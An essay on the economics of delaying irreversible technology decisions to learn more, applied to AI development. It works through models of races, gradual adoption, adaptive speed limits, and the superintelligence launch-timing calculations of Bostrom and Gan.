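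An investor about to build the gas plant gains from waiting only because there may be good news, namely a rise in the price. If the price rises after she builds, she will wish she had built the nuclear plant instead, so the rise is bad news about the gas plant in Bernanke's broad sense, even though it makes that plant more profitable.

Décamps and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a price that fluctuates continuously. Avinash Dixit had argued in 1993 that an investor could value each project separately, pick the one with the more valuable option and invest once the price reached its threshold. Décamps and colleagues showed that this rule is wrong whenever the smaller project is sometimes worth building. The investor should never build either project at the price where the two are equally profitable. She should wait while the price is in a range around that point, then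 build the larger project if the price rises far enough or the smaller one if it falls far enough. She may therefore invest just after prospects have worsened, which never happens in the standard model of a single project.

Décamps and colleagues also let the owner of the small plant switch to the large one later by paying its full cost. The waiting range can still exist, because an owner who switches pays for both plants.

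A society might similarly choose between a limited form of a technology, worth 0.85 with no risk of catastrophe, and the full form, which currently has a 15 per cent risk. The two are equally good today. If research will change the risk to 5 or 25 per cent, waiting to choose raises the expected value by 0.05. A society about to commit permanently to the limited form should therefore wait for possible good news about the full form's safety. If it could later switch to the full form without loss, it could adopt the limited form at once.

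### When a rival may go first

An investor who waits usually assumes that the opportunity will still be there. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, examined what happens when two firms want the same opportunity. One of their examples is web addresses, which were free to register before 1994. An auction site later listed business.com at $7.5 million.

In their model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to enter a market whose value fluctuates. The first to enter has the market to itself until the other follows. Suppose entry costs 100, the firms share the market equally once both enter, and β is 2, as in Pindyck's case. A firm with no rival would wait until the market was worth 200. But if one of two rivals planned to enter at 200, the other would do better to enter at 199, and the first would then want to enter at 198. This undercutting continues until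 the market value at entry is 133, where leading is no better than following. The second firm enters at 400.

Waiting for news still brings a gain in this example, but the rivalry removes two-thirds of the safety margin. If the second firm could win only a tenth of the market, the first would enter at about 101, leaving hardly any margin.

Mason and Weeds also found cases in which rivals wait together. This happens, for example, if firms that invest at the same time each earn at least as much as a lone investor would, and the leader gains nothing from a follower's arrival. Both firms are then better off than if they had entered one after the other. How much waiting a race destroys therefore depends on how much worse it is to come second, and can't be determined from the number of rivals alone.

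Greater uncertainty can even make the leader move sooner, but only if the leader benefits when the follower arrives, as a shopkeeper may when a second shop brings more customers to the street. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and very mild fluctuations, Mason and Weeds calculate that a benefit of about 6 per cent can be enough.

### A race with a shared catastrophe

Tan's account of why the United States and China are speeding up, first published in December 2025, takes the penalty for coming second to its limit. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revision of that paper, models two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that deployment goes well, and D what each player loses in a catastrophe. If S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower, the payoffs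 are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because the follower suffers as much from the leader's mistake as the leader does, so the term cancels when a player compares leading with following. In Bernanke's proof, the good payoff cancels instead.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80 per cent, D is 400 and the winner takes everything. The leader expects −10 and the follower −80, so each player prefers to lead, although both would get 0 if nobody launched. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the leader would expect −730 and the follower −800, so leading would still be better by 70.

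Tan compares three thresholds for the value of the prize. In this example, a player prefers leading to following once the prize is worth 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only above 112.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would launch only above 212.5. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe (a larger D) widens this region because it raises the second threshold and leaves the first unchanged.

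Tan concludes that "warning shots", limited disasters that show how dangerous the technology is, are unlikely to stop the race. Examples might be a market crash caused by a trading system, or a system that balances the electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals. Such an event might persuade both players that D is larger than they thought, but D has cancelled out, so this is unlikely to change their choices.

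### What the race result assumes

The cancellation holds only if the rival is sure to launch when one holds back. Let ρ be the probability that it will. In a winner-takes-all race, launching first is better than holding back if:

πV − I > (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D

The size of the catastrophe, D, affects the decision unless the rival is certain to launch (ρ = 1). If D is 400, a player should launch when the rival's chance of launching is above 12.5 per cent, but if D is 4,000, only when that chance is above 91 per cent. A worse catastrophe can therefore deter players who are not already convinced that the rival will launch.

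This explains why another model gives the opposite answer. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes players who haven't decided whether to race, while Tan's own model takes the rival's acceleration as the default. Both can be right, because in the example neither player gains by launching alone if the other will hold back forever, or by holding back if the other is about to launch. But restraint is fragile. If both players expect the prize to exceed 112.5 one day, each has a reason to launch just before that day, and then to move the launch earlier still to get ahead of the other.

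A warning could also change π instead of D. Evidence that the technology is more likely to fail makes winning the race less attractive, because a failed launch brings no prize. Tan's threshold for leading, I/π in a winner-takes-all race, rises as π falls. But the news would have to be extreme to stop either player. In the example, leading remains better than following as long as the chance of success is above 10 per cent, so evidence that raised the risk of failure from 20 to 85 per cent would not be enough.

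Both players in the basic model are equally careful, but Tan also considers a player who thinks its own technology is more likely to go well than its rival's. To that player, launching first seems to protect everyone, and a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 110, and a catastrophe of 4,000 would raise it to 470. A warning shot could therefore speed up the race. The effect reverses for a player who thinks its rival is safer. If it puts the rival's chance of success at 90 per cent, a catastrophe of 4,000 is enough to make it stand aside.

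The winner-takes-all assumption also matters a lot. If the follower were guaranteed 47 per cent of the prize in the example, the players would wait until the planner's threshold. Tan suggests treaties that share the gains and a financial deposit that a developer loses if it launches unsafely. In Tan's formula, the deposit must be twice D to match the planner's threshold. If D is the loss from a global catastrophe, no company or government could afford that. A smaller deposit still helps, and with a prize of 100, a deposit of 350 would stop the launch. The formula charges the deposit only if the launch fails, although in Tan's text the developer forfeits it for any launch without a safety certificate. If forfeiture were certain, 70 would be enough.

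Finally, Tan compares payoffs at the moment of launch and leaves it to future research to value the option to wait. None of the thresholds includes the volatility of the prize. In the model, fear of a rival can outweigh a negative expected payoff, and the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research. Players who rush therefore lose both news and safety progress, but Tan does not calculate how much of either.

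### Bad news must change what someone does

A society without working brakes gains less by waiting for news, and so does one whose rivals may launch despite the news. If a is the probability that bad news really prevents the launch, then:

gain from waiting = a × E[ max{p1 − p*, 0} ]

If a is zero, even a perfect safety test gives no reason to wait. If five developers are all able to launch, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying an alarm, the chance that all five hold back is only 33 per cent. A safety test worth 0.012 to a single careful society is then worth 0.004, less than the 0.0075 lost by a year's delay.

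One developer's caution may not help. A developer who expects a less careful rival to launch has a reason to ignore the alarm, so the alarm changes nothing even though everyone believes it.

Agreements made before the news arrives can make the news more valuable. If an agreement raised each developer's chance of obeying the alarm from 80 to 95 per cent, all five would hold back 77 per cent of the time. The test would then be worth 0.009, enough to justify a year's wait.

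Monitoring can help too, since a leader who can see that its rival is years behind can wait, at least until a deadline set by the rival's progress. But Tan warns that monitoring may also lead a country to rush out an unsafe system when it sees that its rival is about to win, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize.

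## When information comes only from going ahead

In the earlier examples, a safety test gave its result whether or not anyone used the technology. Suppose instead that researchers can run the test only on a limited version already in use. A society that waits a year before using the technology then learns nothing from the test, however dangerous the technology is, and still loses 0.0075, the earlier figure for lives lost through delay.

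The society could release the limited version instead, and the possibility of bad news is now a reason to do so. If the result comes quickly, the test with 80 per cent detection justifies the release as long as the release itself has less than about a 1.3 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. This is the same limit as for the background hazard during a year's wait.

In 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, argues that the case for such a pause depends on people learning about the harms during it. Economists disagree about whether people would learn about them in that time.

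### Gradual adoption when time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that the danger becomes known over time. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A planner who cares only about average outcomes decides when each sector should switch. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster.

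Let μ be the probability, as judged now, that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it has a chance of about λ of arriving in any given year. As long as none arrives, the planner's estimate falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The estimate μ therefore falls as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's example, where μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

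Adoption can become irreversible only if a disaster strikes. Each sector using the new technology then has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers the damage forever.

Let Q_O and Q_N be the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. A sector that adopts produces αQ_N instead of Q_O, and after a disaster it also suffers damage of δQ_N. If the damage is at least as large as the output, the sector should use the new technology when:

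αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output the sector would give up by waiting. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and locks the sector in, multiplied by the loss if it does. Futures without a disaster do not appear on the right, so the condition has the same form as Bernanke's, applied to one sector at a time. If lock-in were impossible (η = 0), every sector should switch as soon as the new technology became more productive.

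Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer. The least vulnerable should adopt first, and others should follow as the estimated danger falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the two technologies start out equally good, the old one improves by 2 per cent a year, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The chance of lock-in is one half and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table applies their formula to these figures.

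| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors adopting if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. When the estimated chance of a disaster halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much possible damage, so later falls in the estimate allow adoption in more sectors than earlier falls do.

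The faster-improving technology starts to spread sooner but takes longer to reach every sector. In this model, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so greater potential benefits come with greater potential damage. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important relative to all future output. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The wait of almost 60 years also depends on the growth rate of 3.8 per cent being just below the discount rate of 4 per cent, which makes the losses from lock-in enormous.

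In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns nothing from slow adoption, because the disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Going slowly only limits how many sectors are exposed in the meantime. They call this assumption a simplification and defend it on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave deliberate experiments to future work.

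### Gans's case for learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms are discovered only through use. He calls the alternative "lab learning" and thinks it suits drugs and building materials better than technologies that change how people behave. A social media algorithm, for example, might seem harmless in a laboratory because its effects on behaviour appear only after millions of people use it.

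In his model there are two periods. The planner first chooses x, the share of possible uses to allow. Full use brings a benefit of b per period, and also damage of d, which is larger than b, if the technology is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is μ, and if it is, the harm comes to light in the first period with probability x. If no harm appears, the planner's new estimate is:

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

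With no adoption, x is zero and the estimate stays at μ.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the planner values the second period at 90 per cent of the first. If she can't learn anything, she should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If she can learn by using it and withdraw it later, she should adopt it fully at any chance of harm up to 39 per cent. The table shows her prospects if the chance is 35 per cent.

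| Share adopted in the first period | Chance of harm if none appears | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | −0.08 |
| 70% | 14% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.19 |

The planner's estimate starts above the 25 per cent threshold, so only good news can change her decision. A 20 per cent trial is worse than no trial because it carries risk but cannot change what she does. Even if no harm appears, her estimate stays above 25 per cent and she abandons the technology anyway. With these numbers, any trial below 38 per cent of full use is too small to reassure her.

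This result poses a problem for *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an opinion article that recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. The model assumes that information is proportional to use, but a well-designed experiment may reveal much more than that. If a trial with 5 per cent of users had a 70 per cent chance of revealing any harm, it would be worth 0.28 to the same planner, more than full adoption. For companies, Tewari adds the condition that what they gain from a pilot must still be useful when the next generation of models arrives.

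Gans also considers irreversible adoption, where use in the first period continues in the second even if it proves harmful. With the same figures and a 20 per cent chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who can learn by use should begin with 69 per cent. If the chance is 28 per cent, a planner who expected to learn nothing would not adopt at all, but one who can learn by use should begin with 42 per cent. Learning by use therefore reduces initial adoption by an optimistic planner and increases it for a mildly pessimistic one. Lab learning never justifies faster adoption. It leaves first-period adoption unchanged if adoption is reversible, and tends to delay it if not.

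Gans had in mind harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. The argument does not carry over to a launch whose failure would destroy the society, because the first sign of harm would come too late to act on. Steps towards a catastrophic technology are therefore informative only if smaller failures come first.

### Steps that go on producing information

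In Gans's model, a larger first step always reveals more information, all of which arrives by the next period. In *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) studied irreversible steps whose results come in over a long time. For example, a person who buys a new kind of car produces evidence about its reliability for as long as she drives it.

Faster adoption today produces more information for later decisions, but waiting lets the next group decide with better information. Laiho and colleagues note that this benefit of waiting disappears if each step reveals everything at once, because people would learn nothing more from past steps by pausing. Compared with no learning, gradual learning tends to raise the best level of adoption when prospects look poor and lower it when they look good. Gans found the same pattern for irreversible adoption.

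Left to themselves, adopters in this model move too slowly because each wants others to go first and produce the information. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms move too fast because they do not bear all the damage they may cause. Both may be true of the same technology, so we cannot tell whether a market is moving too fast or too slowly just from knowing that it ignores wider consequences.

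### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by going ahead. People learn by waiting as time passes, and they learn by going ahead as the level of the technology rises. The level may mean how powerful the technology is or how widely people use it. It can stay the same or rise, but it can never fall.

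Some discoveries need both time and scale. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for years, so a large but short trial would miss it, and so would a long but small one.

A firm chooses the path, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it does not bear all the harm or because it receives an outsized share of the gains. The regulator works out the path she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information, then makes that path a ceiling. At each date the firm may go up to the ceiling without paying any tax, but no higher. This is an adaptive speed limit, in which the permitted increase depends on what the regulator has learned so far.

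Suppose that from the next step up, society would gain 10 if the technology is safe and lose 30 if it is not, while the firm would gain 10 or lose 10. The step is worthwhile for society if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent, but for the firm it is worthwhile whenever the chance is below 50. If the firm's private evidence puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will hold back voluntarily, and society would agree. At 40 per cent, only the ceiling will stop the firm. The regulator therefore only needs to limit how fast the firm goes, and can let it choose any slower pace.

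Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that this speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however much keener on risk it is. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, her best possible outcome is the one she would get by steering the technology herself, and the limit achieves it. If the firm knows more, society does at least as well, because whenever the firm prefers to stay below the limit, society benefits too.

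The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to her policy. Some schemes offer the same guarantee but include taxes or rewards that she would later want to change. If the technology has a finite number of levels, then among the schemes with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives her reason to switch to a better one, whatever has happened so far.

The theorems give the form of the policy but not how high the ceiling is, and it may be so high that no firm ever reaches it. They also assume that the regulator can enforce the policy. Because the policy is designed to protect against the worst case, a regulator who knew how the firm learns might do better on average with a different one.

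### What remains of the bad news principle

A society in this position does not choose a launch date. It chooses each year how far to climb, and holding back means keeping the level where it is for another year. If the same step will be available next year on the same terms, holding back is better when:

gain from waiting > cost of waiting + value of learning from the step a year sooner

The left side is still Bernanke's and includes only news that would arrive even without taking the step and would make one regret having taken it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's illustration, a firm that stays at a lower level is better off if bad news arrives later, and loses only some early gains if the technology proves beneficial.

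The last term is new and follows a different rule. Both good and bad news from one step can help the society decide about the next. It may go on when it had expected to stop, or the reverse.

Suppose that waiting a year brings a test result worth 0.012 but loses 0.0075 through the delay. If taking the step provides no information, the society should wait. But if the step would provide information worth 0.006 for later decisions, and that value would be lost if the information came a year late, the loss from waiting rises to 0.0135 and the society should take the step now.

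### Time to repair the harm

Koh and Sanguanmoo end with a version in which people can make a harmful technology safe over time, through research or new laws. They assume this becomes harder, or at least no easier, as the level rises. Suppose the technology has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. A year's work would make it safe in a fifth of the harmful cases at a low level, but in only a twentieth at a high level. After that year, the chance of harm would be 8 per cent if the society had stayed at the low level and 9.5 per cent if it had moved to the high one.

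Going slowly now yields safety progress as well as information. An adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee, but the regulator has to base it on how quickly people can repair the harms as well as on what they have learned.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) questions whether the slow period should come first. Stronger AI models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge about today's models may be less useful for later ones. Suppose a pause produces one unit of safety knowledge, and half of it becomes useless once capability rises by a certain amount. A pause before that rise leaves half a unit at the end, while an equally productive pause afterwards leaves a whole one. But pausing later leaves the society less protected during the earlier stage. If research is equally productive at every capability level and none of the knowledge goes out of date, the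 society should pause first.

### Dangers that appear only at scale

Gradual adoption is informative only if limited use of a technology reveals something about wider use. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is harmful, and that the chance of noticing the harm rises in proportion to use, as in Gans's model. If 80 per cent of the possible uses are in place and nobody has seen any harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 5 per cent.

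Now suppose that half of the 20 per cent chance of harm comes from a danger that cannot appear until use passes 80 per cent. The same clean record then lowers the chance of harm only to 13 per cent. Most of that comes from the hidden danger, whose probability has risen from 10 to 11 per cent. A society that assumed all harms appear in proportion to use would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

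*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an earlier model in which the firm learns only by going ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo found that the worst case for a regulator who relies on something like a steady tax on development is that the firm's confidence grows slowly. As long as no disaster happens, the firm becomes just optimistic enough to continue at levels where society would prefer to stop. They call this weak optimism and consider it natural where harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. The result can be arbitrarily bad for society, but a hard limit on the level of development prevents it.

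Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) remark that the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is good evidence about the levels AI has already reached, but not about a danger that begins at a higher level, because the record so far would look the same whether or not that danger was real.

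An extreme case is a tipping point at an unknown level. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) considers someone who draws down a natural reserve that will collapse if it falls below that level. While the reserve stays above its previous minimum, she runs no risk of crossing the tipping point but learns nothing more about where it is. If the collapse is immediate, her risk of crossing the tipping point depends on how low she lets the reserve fall, not on how quickly she draws it down.

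Pace matters again if the consequences take time to appear. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) compares the situation to a skater on thin ice. The first crack may already have formed without the skater knowing, and the ice breaks only later. The paper calls the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". Standing still brings information in this case, but only about the steps already taken. Suppose the probability is 10 per cent just after a step, and a triggered catastrophe takes five years on average to occur. If the society stops climbing and nothing happens for five years, the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

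The best course in the meantime depends on whether retreat would reduce the damage. If it would, Liski and Salanié find that a planner with a high legacy should pull back at first, then return if nothing happens. If retreat would help little, she should go further than she otherwise would, because she may as well enjoy the benefits before the catastrophe comes. In one of their examples of a pandemic that might overwhelm the health system, a planner who gives priority to the economy should cap infections at 50 if she is sure no breakdown is under way, but at 110 if she is sure one is.

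A rule that raises a ceiling when nothing has gone wrong has to allow for the delay between a step and any harm it causes. If a society takes a step every year and harms take five years to appear on average, it will typically have taken several more steps before it sees any harm from the first.

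## Calibrated models of when to launch

The examples so far have used convenient numbers, but two papers from 2026 try to use realistic ones. Bostrom calculates how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a regulator can promise about danger and delay. In both, nearly all the case for waiting comes from safety progress. News about danger plays a small part in Bostrom's paper and none in Gan's.

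### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest lives on average, leaving future generations aside. He assumes these people have 40 years left without superintelligence. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A catastrophe would kill everyone at once.

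If the only choice is between launching today and never launching, launching gives longer lives on average whenever (1 − p0) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, whenever the risk is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Until the launch, people die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year. Call this rate m₀, the death rate after a successful launch m₁ (one in 1,400), and the continuous rate of safety progress g. On these assumptions, people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

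(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

This is almost the earlier rule of launching when the risk falls to h/(g + h), with ordinary deaths as the background hazard. Damon Binder modelled this trade-off in 2021. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when it reaches 19 per cent. The table gives some of the delays that Bostrom finds best.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
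|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in the top right corner as well. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the error.)

Everyone in this model knows today's risk and how fast it will fall, and nobody learns anything while waiting, so safety progress is the only reason for the delays in the table. People who repeated the calculation every year would not postpone the launch forever, because each year the risk would be lower and the remaining wait shorter.

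### What a warning would be worth

To see what bad news could add, suppose that safety work achieves nothing but people who wait get the result of a perfect test. At a risk of 20 per cent, the test lets people keep their remaining 40 years in one case out of five, which is worth 8 years on average. Waiting a year loses about 27 years on average, because one person in 40 dies and misses an expected 1,120 years. The test is therefore worth waiting for only if it takes less than three and a half months.

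This changes if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom also considers someone who values each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before. For her, a life without superintelligence is worth 56 per cent as much as a life after a successful launch, compared with 3 per cent without this discount. The next table applies to a risk of 20 per cent. The best delays are Bostrom's and assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The other two columns follow from his inputs.

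| What people value | Risk above which never launching is better | Best delay for safety work | Longest wait a perfect test alone would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 3.5 months |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 6.9 years |
| The same, if life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 1.9 years |

With discounting alone, a perfect warning could justify a wait of almost seven years, because people then have something valuable to fall back on. Making life after the launch better removes most of that effect. The importance of bad news in this model therefore depends heavily on how people compare an ordinary life with an extremely long or good one, which no safety test can measure.

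Bostrom's fullest model also assumes that people value extra years less when they already have many. The best delay is then 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20 per cent and 8.4 years if it is 50 per cent. In the second case, the risk has fallen to 21 per cent by the time of launch.

### Pausing once the system exists

The calculations so far have assumed that safety progress is equally fast every year. Bostrom thinks it would be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers could then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent for the following year. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and finally to 2 per cent.

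A pause of 1.3 years at that point cuts the risk by 48 per cent. If safety progress before the system exists is 5 per cent a year, the same 1.3 years spent earlier would cut the risk by only 6 per cent. With the system five years away, the best pause after it arrives is nine months if today's risk is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. If people could also speed up development, the best choice in both cases would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

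The advice depends on people actually making the final pause. Bostrom expects its length to be easier to choose than the date the technology arrives, at least in some scenarios, because company leaders or policymakers may decide it deliberately. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. But nearly finished systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and the best pause would then be shorter.

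### Tests that shorten the wait

In one version of the model, people learn about the risk from tests. At the start, they consider it equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

If the system already exists, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk is 40 per cent. The system has a 60 per cent chance of passing, which would lower the estimated risk to 24 per cent. A failure would raise it to 64 per cent, and people would usually continue safety work and test again. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people launch the safest systems after 1.4 years on average and the most dangerous after 8.9 years.

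Bostrom compares this with fixing the best launch date in advance and running no tests. In the same scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another scenario, where safety progress is faster in the later years, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15 to 17 per cent. People are better off with the tests in both cases. Testing shortens the average wait in four of his eight scenarios and lengthens it in the other four.

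Good news can change the decision in Bostrom's model because the decision-maker would otherwise keep waiting for safety work, and a passing result can end the wait. Bernanke's model excludes this effect. His investor would build today if she expected no news, so good news can only confirm that choice.

The gains are small, at most 3.6 per cent of expected utility. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. They can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. He adds that researchers could learn from real tests what to work on, a benefit the model leaves out.

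### How fast people die

The constant death rate has a large effect on the results. Bostrom's rate of one in 40 implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. A constant rate gives the right average lifespan but makes many deaths happen too early, because in reality most people die when they are old.

Under the same rule, using the present death rate of about 0.75 per cent a year raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years when the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The correct figure would be somewhat lower, because people now alive are ageing and will die at a higher rate later. A perfect test would be worth waiting about a year for, instead of three and a half months. Much of the urgency in Bostrom's undiscounted results therefore comes from a simplification about mortality rather than from his ethical viewpoint.

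The best date also differs from person to person. Under Bostrom's rule, someone who expects to live another 70 years should want to wait 5.4 years in this example. Someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch at any risk below 48 per cent. Bostrom argues that prioritising the worst off would bring the launch forward, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

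Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. In the scenario with slow late progress and an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause would grow from 6.3 to 18 years if the death rate fell to the level expected after a launch. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said it had been slow so far. He hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considered another reason to pause late.

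### Objections to Bostrom's viewpoint

Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the viewpoint as the whole truth. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament" of different views.

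The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also reran the model for people who would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they should wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live another 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. So even on Bostrom's other assumptions, a fairly modest concern for future generations outweighs most of the case for hurrying.

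The same reader objected to the 97 per cent threshold. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the simple model, a launch would therefore be justified even if it were certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the threshold shows only when a launch would raise average life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading.

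Several readers pointed out that a launch that went wrong might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude for most people. Such outcomes would have negative value on the scale used here, so counting them would lower the threshold risk and make a warning more valuable.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

In Gan's model, a regulator wants to make two promises before development begins. One is a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard of catastrophe in any month. The other is a development deadline, which allows no milestone to arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Whether she can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, and she must commit before she knows this.

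In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the monthly hazard is:

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

The state hazard comes from running the current model and the step hazard from advancing to a stronger one. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards, for the current model and all later ones.

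The scenario's main inputs are judgements made by the AI Futures Project, a group whose forecasts Kokotajlo helps to write. In the group's example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leaders stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

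Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times as high. S must therefore reach at least the natural logarithm of 57, which is about 4.05. The lab has at most 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the permitted delay of 12. If it spent all its computing power on safety, S would grow by 0.236 a month at the productivity that Gan derives from the group's judgements. Let a be the true productivity as a multiple of that figure. The regulator can keep both promises only if:

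30 × 0.236 × a ≥ 4.05

This requires a to be at least 0.57. If she cannot rule out a lower value, she cannot guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline under any rule. She could guarantee the ceiling and accept a longer delay, or guarantee the deadline and accept more danger. If safety research might achieve nothing, she cannot guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard, however late the deadline.

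A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a lab that does only safety research never develops the final model. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69. The lab spends all its computing power on safety for the first year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

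At a productivity of 0.69, this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the service value in the first two years but only 13 per cent of it over the first five, because most of that value comes late, when AI is better and computing power is more plentiful.

### Where Gan's benefit from waiting comes from

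The AI Futures Project also judged that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce this reduction, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety work would help a lot, and its results are not evidence for that assumption.

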